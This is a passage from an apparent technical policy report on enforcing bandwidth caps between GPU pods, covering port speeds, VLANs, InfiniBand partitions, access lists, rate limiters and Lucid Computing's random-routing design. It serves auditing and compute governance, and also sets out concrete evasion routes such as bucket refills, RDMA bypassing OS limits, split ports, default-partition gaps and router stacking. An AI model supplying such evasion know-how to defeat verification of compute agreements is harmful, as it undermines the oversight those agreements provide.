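The minimum speed of a link is the higher of the minimums at its two ends. An SN5600 switch connected to a ConnectX-8 card can't run the link below 25 Gb/s, although the switch itself supports 10 Gb/s. The manuals are not always consistent about these limits. NVIDIA's hardware manual for the ConnectX-8 lists 10 and 1 Gb/s Ethernet and a single SDR lane on InfiniBand. The release notes for the card's 2025 firmware list nothing below 25 Gb/s Ethernet, or below EDR on InfiniBand, which runs at 25 Gb/s per lane. An auditor should have the operator demonstrate the lowest speed on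 the operator's own equipment before writing it into a rule.

The transceiver, a plug-in module that converts electrical signals to light, can raise the minimum speed further because each model supports only certain speeds. In one example in NVIDIA's InfiniBand manual, the slowest speed a module supports is 56 Gb/s. Running such a port more slowly would mean replacing the module. That costs money but makes the limit harder to reverse, because a 10 Gb/s module can't carry 400 Gb/s at any setting.

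### The arithmetic for a pod

In this example, a rack of 72 GPUs forms one pod, and each GPU has one 400 Gb/s scale-out port. The scale-up network already connects the GPUs to each other, so every scale-out port can count as part of the uplink. The table compares several settings with two of the proposed caps, 1 Gb/s and 1 Mb/s per pod.

| Ports left on | Combined rate in each direction | Compared with 1 Gb/s | Compared with 1 Mb/s |
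|---|---|---|---|
| 72 at 400 Gb/s | 28,800 Gb/s (3,600 GB/s) | 28,800 times | 29 million times |
| 72 at 25 Gb/s | 1,800 Gb/s (225 GB/s) | 1,800 times | 1.8 million times |
| 72 at 10 Gb/s | 720 Gb/s (90 GB/s) | 720 times | 720,000 times |
| 1 at 10 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s (1.25 GB/s) | 10 times | 10,000 times |
| 1 at 1 Gb/s | 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) | equal | 1,000 times |
| 1 at 10 Mb/s | 10 Mb/s (1.25 MB/s) | a hundredth | 10 times |

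Slowing all 72 ports in a rack of GB200s to the ConnectX-8's minimum of 25 Gb/s would hardly affect training. The rack would need about 160 GB/s for ordinary data parallelism, based on Scher and Thiergart's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, and the slowed ports would still provide 225 GB/s. With cards that go down to 10 Gb/s, the rack would have 90 GB/s and could train at slightly more than half speed.

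Turning ports off makes a much larger difference. With a single 10 Gb/s port, exchanging Llama's gradients takes almost 11 minutes, while computing each batch takes a few seconds. This rules out ordinary data parallelism, but not low-communication training. Participants in the Covenant-72B run uploaded their updates at 110 Mb/s, about a ninetieth of this port's capacity.

Leaving a single port on works only if the servers can share it, usually through a switch inside the pod. If each server has its own cable to a switch elsewhere, turning off the other ports disconnects the other servers. Operators also dislike relying on one cable, but a backup port doubles the available rate unless it stays off until needed.

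The SN5400 and SN5600 have one or two additional ports that can run at 1 Gb/s. Using one of these as the only uplink would meet the looser cap exactly. Some older kinds of port can run even slower. NVIDIA's Ethernet manual includes a switch with 48 copper ports that can run at 10 Mb/s, ten times the strict cap. A rack of recent GPUs would need close to that speed, about 12 Mb/s, to serve DeepSeek-R1 at full speed. An auditor who accepted a 10 Mb/s cap could enforce it with port speed alone, though the operator might have to add a cheap switch and move some cables. The strict 1 Mb/s cap needs a device that limits traffic to less than its port speed.

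These figures cover only the scale-out network. If each of the rack's 18 servers also has a storage card and a front-end card, each with its own connection out of the pod, those cards add 900 Gb/s even at 25 Gb/s each. Splitting ports can also mislead an auditor. An administrator can split one 800 Gb/s port on an SN5600 into four ports, each set as low as 10 Gb/s. The socket can then carry up to 40 Gb/s, while the port list shows 10 Gb/s for each port. The rule should therefore limit the total for the pod.

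Capping a port's speed also slows model loading. Llama 3.1 405B, at 810 GB, would take 1 hour and 48 minutes to load at 1 Gb/s and seven and a half days at 10 Mb/s. An operator who changes models often would need to raise the port speed each time, and the auditor would need to confirm that the operator had lowered it again.

### Advantages of limiting the port itself

A port-speed cap limits all traffic through the port, whether it carries gradients, stored data or users' questions, and even if the operator encrypts or relabels it. This includes RDMA traffic, which a limit in the server's operating system could miss. Short bursts can't exceed the cap either, because the signal itself runs at the lower rate.

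The cap is easy to read because each port has one speed, but the auditor needs the actual speed as well as the setting. In one of NVIDIA's examples, a port is set to "auto" while its link runs at 1 Gb/s. If someone raised the speed at the other end, the link could become faster without any change to this setting.

Both ends of a link must agree on its speed, which is most useful when different parties control them. If the operator controls both, raising the speed takes two changes instead of one, which is a small obstacle. But if the uplink ends at a switch that the auditor or an independent internet provider controls, the operator can't raise the speed alone.

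### Scale-up links

Administrators can also slow some scale-up links. In *Disable individual links of NVLink 2.0*, an old thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked how to run one link instead of three, or all of them at half speed, and learned that neither was possible. According to the *Change Log* for NVIDIA's GPU management library, NVIDIA later added a bandwidth setting for all the GPUs in a system in driver version 535, and one for individual GPUs in version 570.

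The system-wide NVLink setting can run the links at full speed, about three quarters of full speed, about half, or a minimum speed, or turn them off. NVIDIA has deprecated this setting for Blackwell GPUs, the generation that includes the GB200, and for later ones. Another command puts some of a GPU's links to sleep and leaves the rest active. Turning NVLink off doesn't isolate the GPUs, because they can still exchange data over PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a server.

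These controls are poorly suited to enforcing a pod boundary because they slow all of a GPU's links, including those it needs to run a model with other GPUs in its pod. An operator whose scale-up network is larger than the permitted pod would do better to split that network into separate groups and keep the links within each group fast.

### The export-control threshold of 2022

The United States has already tried regulating AI hardware by the speed of its links. In October 2022, it began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered chips that exceeded a threshold for computing power and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s (4,800 Gb/s) or more, the speed of NVIDIA's A100. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the think tank CSIS, explains that regulators assumed AI capabilities depended both on the power of individual chips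 and on connecting large numbers of them.

NVIDIA responded by designing chips for the Chinese market that stayed under the threshold. According to CSIS, the A800 ran at 400 GB/s and the H800 at 300 GB/s. NVIDIA limited the speed at manufacture, so buyers could not raise it by changing a setting.

BIS dropped the link-speed threshold in October 2023 and relied instead on measures of computing power, including computing power relative to the chip's area. CSIS argues that the original rule underestimated how far developers could get with larger numbers of weaker chips. The threshold was also easy to evade, because a manufacturer could understate a chip's link speed or sell a chip with a "configurable" speed that the buyer could adjust later. A port-speed limit set through configuration has the same weakness.

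The failure of the 2022 threshold is weak evidence against much lower caps, because a single A800 could still exchange data at 3,200 times the rate that a 1 Gb/s cap would allow an entire pod. BIS also kept the general idea, since the document that removed the threshold contains its example of a 256-accelerator product with a slow outside link.

The episode shows how quickly companies design around a published number. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI work, she would control it "the very next day". Operators could also design around a port-speed rule, by connecting more ports or putting more accelerators behind each one.

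## Segmentation: VLANs, partitions, access lists and separate switches

Segmentation divides a network into groups of machines that can't reach each other, and leaves traffic within each group at full speed. A slow port, by contrast, limits how fast a pod can send data but not where the data can go.

A pod boundary needs both segmentation and speed limits. At least one path has to stay open for users' traffic, and that path needs a speed limit. Every other path has to be closed or slowed, because one forgotten 400 Gb/s port could send an update the size of Covenant-72B's in 0.04 seconds. The same update would take four and a half hours at 1 Mb/s.

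Segmentation is especially important for pods made of many servers. The 16 servers in a pod of 128 H100s exchange intermediate results over the scale-out network, so their ports have to stay fast. These servers often share switches with other pods. Juniper (2025) describes clusters with a "rail-optimized" layout, in which each GPU in a server connects to a different switch, and each switch serves the same-numbered GPU in many servers. In this layout, the boundary between two pods runs through every switch they share.

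In the examples below, a server in pod A tries to send a packet to a server in pod B.

### VLANs and overlays

Virtual local area networks, or VLANs, divide one physical Ethernet network into separate logical ones. Each VLAN is labeled with one of 4,096 numbers, which switches can write into a short tag on each frame, the unit in which Ethernet carries data. A port that leads to a server is usually an access port, which belongs to a single VLAN. According to Arista's *Virtual LANs (VLANs)*, a switch manual, access ports drop frames tagged for any other VLAN. Links between switches usually use trunk ports, which carry several VLANs and keep the tags so that the next switch can tell which VLAN each frame belongs to.

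Suppose pod A's ports are in VLAN 10 and pod B's are in VLAN 20. When a server in pod A sends a frame to a server in pod B, the switch assigns the frame to VLAN 10 and looks for the destination only among that VLAN's ports. If the switch doesn't find the destination, it normally sends the frame to every other port in VLAN 10, but none of those ports leads to pod B. Setting up this boundary takes one line per port in the switch's configuration.

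VLANs only stop the switch from forwarding frames directly between VLANs. A server sends packets for other networks to a router, and most data center switches can also act as routers. If the switch has an address in both VLANs, it will forward packets from VLAN 10 to VLAN 20 unless another rule blocks them. An auditor therefore can't tell from the VLAN numbers alone whether pod A can reach pod B.

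Large data centers often use overlay networks, which allow many more segments than VLANs do. The most common type is VXLAN, which Mahalingam (2014) specified. A device at the edge of the network wraps each frame inside an ordinary internet packet, and a device at the other end unwraps it. The switches in between forward the outer packet like any other. Arista explains that each segment has a 24-bit identifier, which allows about 16.8 million segments.

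Either a switch or a DPU can wrap the frames. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, part of the manual for its data center control software, describes DPUs that keep a separate routing table for each virtual network. When pod A sends a packet to pod B, the DPU finds no route to pod B in pod A's table and doesn't deliver the packet. This requires no changes to the switches that the servers plug into, so an auditor who checked only those switches' settings could miss the boundary.

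According to NVIDIA, if the software has no information on how a DPU should be configured, it keeps the server on an administrative network, away from customers' traffic. Virtual networks are also separate by default, but a single command can connect them.

### InfiniBand partitions

InfiniBand divides a network with partition keys, which the subnet manager assigns. NVIDIA describes the process in its security guidelines:

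1. The administrator decides which machines belong to each partition.
2. The subnet manager writes a table of permitted keys into each network card and, if the administrator has turned on enforcement at the switches, into the neighboring switch port.
3. An application that sends data can only choose a key from its own card's table, and the card puts that key in every packet.
4. The receiving card or its neighboring switch compares the key with its own table and discards the packet if nothing matches.

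If pod A is in partition 1 and pod B is in partition 2, a packet from pod A to pod B carries key 1. The switch port connected to pod B's server has only key 2 in its table, so it drops the packet.

Each key has 16 bits. Fifteen identify the partition, and the other shows whether the machine is a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with every machine in the partition, but limited members can't communicate with each other.

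The distinction between full and limited membership matters most in the default partition, which lets the subnet manager communicate with every machine. In NVIDIA's management software, machines are full members of the default partition unless the administrator changes this. NVIDIA recommends making them limited members, so they can reach the manager but not each other. An operator who creates a partition for each pod but skips this step leaves pods A and B connected at full speed.

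The machine that runs the subnet manager holds the main record of the partitions, and the cards and switches hold copies. A separate password, the management key, stops other machines from altering those copies. Partition membership alone does not limit speed. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning* describes the rate limit for a partition as a separate setting.

### Access lists

An access list is a set of rules that a device uses to permit or drop packets. The rules can match a packet's source and destination addresses, its protocol, and the port number that identifies the program it is for. The device reads the list from the top and applies the first rule that matches.

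| Order | Action | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permit | Pod A | Storage servers |
| 2 | Drop | Pod A | Pod B |
| 3 | Permit | Anywhere | Anywhere |

The packet from pod A to pod B doesn't match the first rule but matches the second, so the device drops it. If an administrator moved the third rule to the top while tracing a fault, the same packet would get through, even though the list would still contain the rule to drop it.

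Many switches drop packets that match no rule in the access list, but the packet filter built into Linux lets them through unless an administrator changes the default. Two devices with identical lists can therefore treat the same packet differently.

An access list takes effect only where an administrator applies it, to traffic either entering or leaving a port. The list above blocks traffic from pod A to pod B but not from pod B to pod A. What gets through depends on the kind of filter:

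- A stateless filter judges each packet separately. Pod B can send data to pod A, but pod A's acknowledgments can't get back. Ordinary connections fail, while one-way transfers still work.
- A stateful filter keeps track of connections and permits replies. Pod A can't open a connection to pod B, but pod B can open one to pod A, and data then flows both ways.

In both cases, a connection test from pod A would fail, and an administrator could easily conclude that the boundary was working, so the test has to run from both sides.

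The list also has to cover the protocol that RDMA uses. Over Ethernet this is normally UDP, so a list that blocks only TCP, which most ordinary connections use, lets RDMA through. A filter in the server's operating system may miss RDMA traffic altogether.

### Partitions of the scale-up network

Administrators can also partition a scale-up network that is too large for one pod. On NVLink, GPUs read and write each other's memory directly, and the control software sets up addresses and routes that keep these requests within a partition. A GPU in one pod therefore can't establish an NVLink connection to a GPU in another. Each GPU can belong to only one partition, so no GPU can pass data between partitions over NVLink.

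NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how to split a rack of 72 GPUs into two groups of 36. The administrator logs in to one of the rack's NVLink switches, deletes the default partition, creates two empty ones and adds the GPUs one at a time. The administrator then has to reset the GPUs or restart their servers. Until then, a GPU can report a different partition number than the switch does, so an auditor should compare the two.

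Repairs can accidentally undo the division. According to NVIDIA (2025), a rack normally starts with all its GPUs in one default partition, and GPUs that technicians add later may join it automatically, depending on the configuration. If an administrator defines partitions by position in the rack, moving a server to another slot can also move its GPUs to another partition.

NVLink partitions have no effect on other networks or storage. If the two halves of the rack still share a scale-out network, they can exchange gradients over it.

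### Separate switches

The simplest form of segmentation is to give each pod its own switches and run no cables between pods. A packet from pod A can't reach pod B because no port on pod A's switches leads there, and no switch setting can change that.

The separation has to cover every network. Juniper's test lab has two clusters with separate GPU networks but shared front-end and storage networks. In one cluster, each AMD server has a 100 Gb/s front-end link, so a pod of 16 such servers would have 1,600 Gb/s (200 GB/s) in total, more than ordinary data parallelism on Llama 3.1 405B needs. AMD's software for coordinating communication between GPUs already sends control messages over the front-end network, so the servers can reach each other there.

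Nokia's *AI Cluster with Backend, Frontend, and Storage Networks* (2025) puts front-end and storage traffic on the same switches and separates the two with virtual networks. An operator with this layout could physically separate the pods' GPU networks and still depend on settings to separate their front-end and storage traffic.

### How a boundary fails by accident

New switch ports usually start in VLAN 1, which Microchip's *Controlling VLAN Configuration* lists as the default for access ports. If a technician replaces a switch and forgets to reassign one port in pod A and one in pod B, both ports stay in VLAN 1 and can exchange data at full speed. The other seven scale-out ports on each server may still be in the right pod, so the two servers can relay data for all the rest. US Defense Department security rules, published by Tenable as *DISA STIG Arista MLS EOS 4.2x L2S v2r1*, require administrators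 to move every access port out of the default VLAN because that VLAN can end up spanning the whole network.

Trunk ports cause a more serious version of the problem. On Microchip's switches, they belong to every VLAN by default, so a server on a port mistakenly set up as a trunk can tag its own frames for any VLAN.

A server connected to two pods can pass data between them if its software allows it, even when every switch is configured correctly. Login servers, job schedulers and monitoring systems often have a connection to each pod. Such machines are a normal part of network design. NVIDIA's diagram of InfiniBand partitions shows a network card that belongs to two of them, and NVIDIA's control software lets one machine join several virtual networks.

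Shared storage is harder to deal with because no machine has to forward traffic between the pods. A program in pod A can write a file of gradients, and a program in pod B can read it. Each pod communicates only with the storage servers, which the rules allow, so neither a partition key nor an access list would stop the exchange. The operator has to either give each pod storage that the other can't read or apply the bandwidth cap to the storage link.

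### What tests of GPU clouds have found

GPU clouds use segmentation to separate customers who rent parts of the same cluster. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests how well this works as part of its ClusterMAX ratings. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reports that many providers gave the testers a supposedly isolated cluster of two or four servers, from which they could see far more than their own 16 or 32 network endpoints. These providers had set partition keys incorrectly or not at all, even though SemiAnalysis had sent them its criteria in August 2025, which asked specifically about partition keys and VLANs.

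The next round of tests ran from April to July 2026 and covered 32 clusters from 25 providers. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, describe two InfiniBand faults in detail:

- One provider had created a new partition but left the default partition active. A standard query returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which identified other customers.
- Another provider had made the testers' four servers full members of both their own partition and the default one, which contained every server on the network. The four servers failed a basic connection test with each other, yet the testers could list 80 machines. The provider had also set no management key, and blamed the rush to hand over the cluster.

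The team also found front-end networks with no VLANs or overlays, management networks open to customers, and storage systems that didn't enforce access rules properly. On at least one server, a customer could reach the DPU that was supposed to enforce the network boundary.

SemiAnalysis gives no count for most of these faults, so its findings don't show how common each one is. Listing the 80 machines also doesn't prove that it was possible to send them data, because some of the tools that listed them use subnet management packets, which InfiniBand exempts from partition checks. The full membership in the default partition is better evidence of a real gap, since full members can send data to every other member.

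Oracle, which runs large GPU clouds, notes that InfiniBand's designers did not plan for hostile customers with root access, and that securing it against them is notoriously difficult. But most of the faults SemiAnalysis found required no skill to exploit, and its testers found both InfiniBand problems with an ordinary package of diagnostic tools.

Cloud providers have strong commercial reasons to keep customers apart, and they still made these mistakes. An operator subject to a bandwidth limit has less reason to notice such a mistake, because all the machines belong to the same company and a missing boundary causes no complaints or failed jobs. The auditor would also struggle to tell a mistake from cheating, because a port left in the default VLAN looks the same either way. A rule that relies on segmentation should therefore set a deadline for the operator to find and close such gaps, whatever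 their cause.

### Physical and logical separation compared

Two pods that share switches look the same whether or not the settings separate them. If each pod has its own switches, an inspector can follow every cable that leaves the pod's racks, check where it ends and seal the unused ports. The inspector doesn't need a password or have to trust the operator's software. Cankaya makes a similar argument about monitoring networks: physical separation leaves fewer paths to cover, and the location of a wire is stronger evidence than the labels in a packet.

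The methods also differ in how quickly an operator can reconnect two pods. The times in this table are rough estimates, except the InfiniBand time, which is based on the default in NVIDIA's control software.

| Method | Where the boundary is | What reconnecting two pods takes |
|---|---|---|
| VLAN | Each switch's configuration | A command per port; seconds |
| Overlay | DPUs or edge switches | One command to connect two virtual networks; seconds to minutes |
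| InfiniBand partition | Subnet manager, with copies in devices | A change of membership; about a minute |
| Access list | Switches or DPUs | One new rule at the top; seconds |
| Scale-up partition | Control software on an NVLink switch | Several commands and a GPU reset; minutes |
| Separate switches | The cabling | A cable and two transceivers; minutes for one link, days for hundreds |

NVIDIA's software compares the actual InfiniBand partitions with the intended ones every 60 seconds and removes any machine that doesn't belong. This corrects an accidental change in the subnet manager but doesn't protect against the operator, who can change the intended partitions and have the software apply them at its next check.

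Reconnecting physically separate pods can also be quick on a small scale. A single 800 Gb/s cable between their switches carries 100 GB/s, about three-quarters of what a pod needs for ordinary data parallelism on Llama 3.1 405B. With free ports and spare transceivers, one technician could install the cable in minutes, and an administrator could then set up the routes. But someone has to enter the building, and the cable stays visible while the pods use it. A large training run would need a cable like this for each of its many pods, and cameras or seals would make them hard to hide.

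The main drawback of physical separation is the expense and work of changing an existing cluster. In a rail-optimized layout, giving every pod its own switches means buying more switches and moving many cables. Unplugging the cables above the first level of switches is much easier and isolates a whole group of servers at once. On InfiniBand, each isolated group then needs its own subnet manager. If the group is larger than the permitted pod, the operator still needs VLANs or partition keys to divide it.

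Combining physical isolation with network settings limits how much an operator can gain by changing the settings. Suppose each physically isolated group has 256 H100s, divided by settings into two pods of 128. An operator who removed the division would have 256 H100s working together, not the tens of thousands in the whole cluster. Training Llama 3.1 405B on 256 H100s would still take about 12 years.

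## Rate limits: policing and shaping

Ports on AI equipment rarely run below 10 Gb/s, and segmentation leaves at least one path open for users. A rate limiter can slow that path much further. It is a function in a switch, network card or operating system that counts the data passing through and holds it to a chosen rate, such as 1 Mb/s on a 400 Gb/s port. It can also set a different limit for each direction, whereas port speed is normally the same in both.

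### The token bucket

Most rate limiters use a method called the token bucket. A token here is permission to send one byte, and has nothing to do with the tokens of text that a language model processes. The device adds tokens to a counter at a steady rate r and stops when the counter reaches a maximum b, the burst size. A packet of 1,500 bytes conforms to the limit if the counter holds at least 1,500 tokens, and sending it uses them up. In any interval of length t, the conforming traffic is therefore at most:

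r × t + b

A bucket that starts full contributes b, and the device adds r × t during the interval. The table applies the formula to a 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) limit with a small and a large burst size.

| Interval | Most data with a 1 MB burst | Most data with a 7.5 GB burst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 126 MB | 7.6 GB |
| 1 minute | 7.5 GB | 15 GB |
| 1 hour | 450 GB | 457.5 GB |

An auditor can't distinguish these two limits by reading only the rate. A 400 Gb/s port can empty the larger bucket in 0.15 seconds, enough to send the 2 GB update from the Covenant-72B run almost four times. A rule that sets an average rate also allows bursts. If the limit is 1 Gb/s averaged over each minute, an operator can send 7.5 GB at the end of one minute and another 7.5 GB at the start of the next.

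Over an hour, the larger burst adds less than 2%, so it would hardly help someone who trains for months unless they can refill the bucket. A new limiter usually starts with a full bucket, so an administrator could reapply the same setting every second and get a fresh burst each time, while the configuration always showed the right values. With a 1 MB burst, doing this adds less than 1% to a 1 Gb/s limit, but under a 1 Mb/s limit it adds eight times the permitted rate. A rule should therefore specify the burst size as well as the rate. The burst can't be tiny, because ordinary traffic arrives in clumps and the limiter would reject much of it.

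### Dropping the excess or delaying it

Policing and shaping differ in how they handle a packet when the bucket has too few tokens. A policer either drops the packet, or marks it as excess and lets it through. A policer that only marks packets doesn't limit traffic by itself, although its configuration may look much like that of a policer that drops them.

A shaper holds the packet in a queue until there are enough tokens. This suits users' traffic better than policing because brief excesses arrive late instead of getting lost. But the queue has to be short. At 400 Gb/s, a 100 MB queue fills in two milliseconds, but at 1 Mb/s it takes over 13 minutes to drain, and a user's question at the back would wait the whole time. Once the queue is full, a shaper drops packets as a policer does.

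Both methods cause trouble for RDMA, which works best on a network that drops almost no packets. With older Ethernet cards, the sender has to resend everything from the lost packet onward. RDMA senders also commonly slow down when switches mark packets to signal congestion. A policer that drops packets without such marks gives senders little warning, so the useful rate can fall far below the limit.

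Shaping can also slow traffic that it isn't meant to limit. Many RDMA networks on Ethernet use pause messages, which a switch sends to its neighbors when a queue is nearly full. A shaper at the pod boundary could fill its queue and cause pauses further back, slowing traffic that never leaves the pod. InfiniBand has a similar problem because its senders wait until the receiver has room. The lowest rate InfiniBand defines for a single connection is 2.5 Gb/s, well above the proposed caps.

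An operator can avoid most of this by using an access list to block RDMA at the boundary, leaving the uplink to ordinary connections. Users' questions and answers don't need RDMA. The rate limit is still necessary, because a cheater can send gradients over an ordinary connection or write software that tolerates packet loss. An auditor should assume that a determined operator can use the full permitted rate.

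### Why the server's operating system misses RDMA

An ordinary program gives its data to the operating system, which divides it into packets, checks them against its filters and places them in a queue for the network card. Linux applies its rate limits in that queue.

RDMA uses the operating system only for preparation. A program has the operating system reserve memory and set up a queue on the network card. The program then writes its requests directly to the card, which fetches the data from memory, builds the packets and sends them. The card can even read from a GPU's memory without involving the main processor. The packets never enter the queue where Linux would have delayed them, so a server's settings can show a 1 Mb/s limit while RDMA traffic leaves at 400 Gb/s.

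The operating system's traffic counters can also miss RDMA traffic, so a monitoring program has to read the counters on the card's physical port, which include it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their prototype on plain Ethernet without RDMA between the GPUs, so their results don't show whether the monitor would have detected RDMA traffic.

### Where the limiter can sit

A rate limiter can sit in five places, which differ in the traffic they cover and the lowest rate they can enforce. The rates below are typical, but they vary by device model.

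| Place | Lowest rate | RDMA |
|---|---|---|
| Server operating system | A few kb/s | Missed |
| NIC firmware | 100 Mb/s per traffic class on NVIDIA's ConnectX cards | Covered |
| DPU | A few kb/s with common software | Covered on the DPU's own links |
| Switch port | Often a few kb/s for policing, higher for some shapers | Covered |
| Separate inline device | Depends on the design | Covered |

Linux enforces low rate limits accurately, and its errors mostly leave traffic below the limit. For example, according to the manual for its token bucket filter, a 10 Mb/s limit needs a bucket of at least 10 KB, or traffic will run below the chosen rate.

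The NIC's limits are coarser. NVIDIA's Linux driver for ConnectX cards sets them in steps of 100 Mb/s for each class of traffic and rounds anything lower up to 100 Mb/s. An administrator who asked for 1 Mb/s would get 100 Mb/s, and a rack with 72 such cards could still send 7.2 Gb/s. The same cards offer finer limits for virtual machines, but these help only if all traffic from the server goes through them.

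A DPU can limit both ordinary and RDMA traffic without depending on the server's operating system. The company Amodo has built a prototype that limits each server in a rack this way. But servers often have a DPU for storage or general traffic and separate NICs for the scale-out network, and the DPU cannot control traffic on those NICs.

A switch can limit all the traffic that passes through it, but the rate it applies may differ from the one the administrator enters. The hardware sets rates in fixed steps, so the switch rounds the entered value. Large switch chips also contain several forwarding pipelines, and on some models a limit for a group of ports applies separately in each pipeline. A 1 Mb/s limit could then let through 4 Mb/s on a chip with four pipelines. The auditor can find such errors by having the operator send as much data as possible and measuring the rate that gets through.

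Another problem with limiting individual servers or cards is that the pod's cap must be divided among them. A 1 Mb/s cap split across 72 limiters would allow each 14 kb/s, even if only one server or card needed to send anything. A single limiter where the uplink leaves the pod avoids this.

An inline device is a separate box in the path of the uplink. It only has to count bytes, so the traffic can stay encrypted. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* suggests that two parties that distrust each other could each build one and connect them in series. The lower limit then applies, and neither party can raise it alone. Inline devices require new equipment and physical protection of the cables, so they go beyond a pure configuration limit.

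### Getting a model into the pod

A cap low enough to obstruct training also obstructs loading a model. Scher and Thiergart calculate that Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s. An operator can't run a service with that delay, so every design with a strict cap needs an exception for loading, which a cheater will try to use.

A limit on total data transferred over a longer period could replace the cap. To load the model's 810 GB once every 48 hours, a pod would need an average of 37.5 Mb/s. If the operator could use that allowance at any time, a Covenant-sized update of 2 GB would take seven minutes to send. With about three minutes of computing between updates, a pod of 128 H100s would train roughly three and a half times slower, compared with 95 times slower under the 1 Mb/s cap.

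Scher and Thiergart's high-speed window allows the same amount of data, but only during one period. Between windows, a pod training at the pace of Llama 3.1 405B would complete about 28,000 steps. The low-communication experiments they reviewed went up to 500 steps between exchanges, and copies of the model that train separately for much longer may drift too far apart for averaging them to be useful. The window is therefore much safer than a 48-hour total, at least against pre-training.

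The length of the window still matters. A 400 Gb/s port can load the model in 16 seconds, but in an hour it could carry 180 TB, over 200 times the size of the model. A good rule would close the window once the declared amount had passed. It would also require the pod to keep a copy of the model in its own storage, so that a crash wouldn't leave the pod idle for up to two days or give the operator a reason to ask for extra windows.

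In a configuration-only version, one scheduled command would raise the pod's limit and another would restore it. If the second command failed, the limit would stay raised until someone noticed. With Scher and Thiergart's physical switch, an inspector could see the lapse directly.

Keeping the outbound cap in place while a model loads reduces the risk further. Scher and Thiergart suggest adjusting the inbound and outbound limits to match what the operator says the pod is doing, with a very low outbound limit for a pod that generates long answers.

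A strict outbound limit can slow loading by accident, though, because the receiver in an ordinary TCP transfer sends back a small acknowledgment for about every two packets. With standard 1,500-byte packets, the acknowledgments come to roughly 2% of the data received. An outbound cap of 1 Mb/s would therefore hold incoming data to about 45 Mb/s, and Llama would take 40 hours to load. Larger packets or less frequent acknowledgments would help, but the operator has to plan for them.

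An outbound cap does little against reinforcement learning, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin's trusted loading server could help. If the server only computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and compares it with a list of declared models, the auditor doesn't need to see the model. An operator who trained continuously would have to declare a new version every day or two, which the auditor would notice. The hash wouldn't show what was in each version, so the auditor would have to decide how many to allow or ask to examine them. The server would also be a valuable target for attackers, since every model passes through it.

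### Lucid Computing's random routing

Lucid Computing's 2026 design avoids very low caps by also restricting where data can go. It aims to prevent the training of models larger than those the pods are allowed to serve. Each pod is a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs with 30.5 TB of fast memory, including 13.5 TB of GPU memory. Lucid chose this size to serve a model like Anthropic's Claude Fable, which it estimates has 6 trillion parameters.

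Each pod may send and receive 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s), averaged over 60 seconds. Lucid derived the cap from the most input a rack could process, about 450,000 tokens per second. That is 5 to 6 MB/s of text, including an allowance for encryption and formatting. A service that handles many images might need 30 to 60 MB/s. The cap is at least twice that, so a compliant operator should never notice it. The design makes no exception for loading models, so a 6 TB model would take more than 13 hours to load.

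A router sends every request to a random pod, and pods can't communicate directly. Any tools the model uses, such as web search, run outside the pod and return their results as new requests. Cameras, inspections and enclosures guard against hidden connections.

Suppose an operator tries to train a model with 60 trillion parameters in these pods. Training needs memory for gradients and other working data as well as for the model. Even at 8 bytes per parameter, which is a low figure, training takes 480 TB, or the fast memory of 16 pods. The operator therefore has to divide the model into 16 stages, one per pod. Each token's intermediate results must cross the 15 boundaries between stages once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass.

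The router makes this harder because only one pod in 16 holds the right stage for any given message. A message sent to a random pod is usually wasted, so the operator has to send it about 16 times on average. Lucid combines these effects in a formula for the minimum slowdown, I:

I ≥ τ × 2(S − 1) × d / (f × β)

| Symbol | Meaning | Lucid's value |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Training tokens per second per pod without limits | 12,000 |
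| S | Number of stages | 16 |
| d | Bytes per token at each boundary | 32,768, or 8,192 with fourfold compression |
| f | Share of pods holding the right stage | 1/16 |
| β | Bandwidth cap | 125 MB/s |

With compression, training slows by a factor of about 375, which Lucid rounds down to its claim of at least 350. Without compression, the factor is about 1,500. If the operator can use only GPU memory, the model needs 36 stages and the factor rises to about 7,800. Lucid's example is a run of 10^27 FLOP, which 440 unrestricted racks could finish in three months. At the lower estimate, 10,000 restricted racks would need about four years.

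The calculation comes from an appendix that Lucid generated with Claude, which makes more cautious claims than the main text. The appendix's main claim is a slowdown of at least 100 times. It also gives a figure of 140 times if compression improves further and the model has an unusually narrow design. These are engineering estimates, and Lucid describes the rule about wasted messages as a heuristic rather than a proof.

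Most of the claimed slowdown comes from the router. Without the factor of 16 for misdirected messages, the estimated slowdown with compression falls from 375 to about 24. An operator who could choose which pods belonged to which router could remove that factor by putting a hundred pods with the same stage behind one router, so that every random choice would be correct. The appendix calls this the most important remaining risk.

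Lucid's remedy is for the auditor to assign pods to routers and shuffle the assignments regularly. After each shuffle, a cheater would have to move 14 to 30 TB of training data into every pod, which takes 30 to 70 hours at the cap. In many clusters, however, the assignments would themselves be network settings, which an administrator could change. The operator also mustn't be able to predict the router's random choices, or it could time each message to reach the right pod.

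Random routing also creates extra computation for honest operators. A service normally sends each new message in a conversation to the machine that holds the KV cache for the earlier ones. Under Lucid's design, the next message probably goes to another pod, which has to process the whole conversation again. If a model takes 100 steps on a task and each adds 1,000 tokens, the pods process about 5 million tokens instead of 100,000. Lucid includes the repeated text in its bandwidth estimate but leaves the effect on performance for further research.

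The strongest objection is that smaller models might still be trained efficiently across many pods. At 8 bytes per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters needs 24 TB for training and fits in one pod. Lucid says that its claims don't cover models of this size, but that the cap and the router would still prevent such training. That seems too optimistic. If updates could be compressed as much as in the Covenant-72B run, each would be about 82 GB and take 11 minutes to send at 1 Gb/s. A server outside the pods could average the updates and return the result in another 11 minutes. Random routing would hardly matter because every pod needs the same data.

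If the pods trained for an hour between exchanges, the run would be only a little over a third slower. On Lucid's assumptions about speed and batch size, an hour is roughly 200 steps, which is within the range tested in small low-communication experiments. No one has published a run like this at 3 trillion parameters, and it might work less well at that size. But Lucid's 350-fold estimate doesn't apply to every large model, and an agreement to stop all new large models would need a much lower cap or smaller pods.

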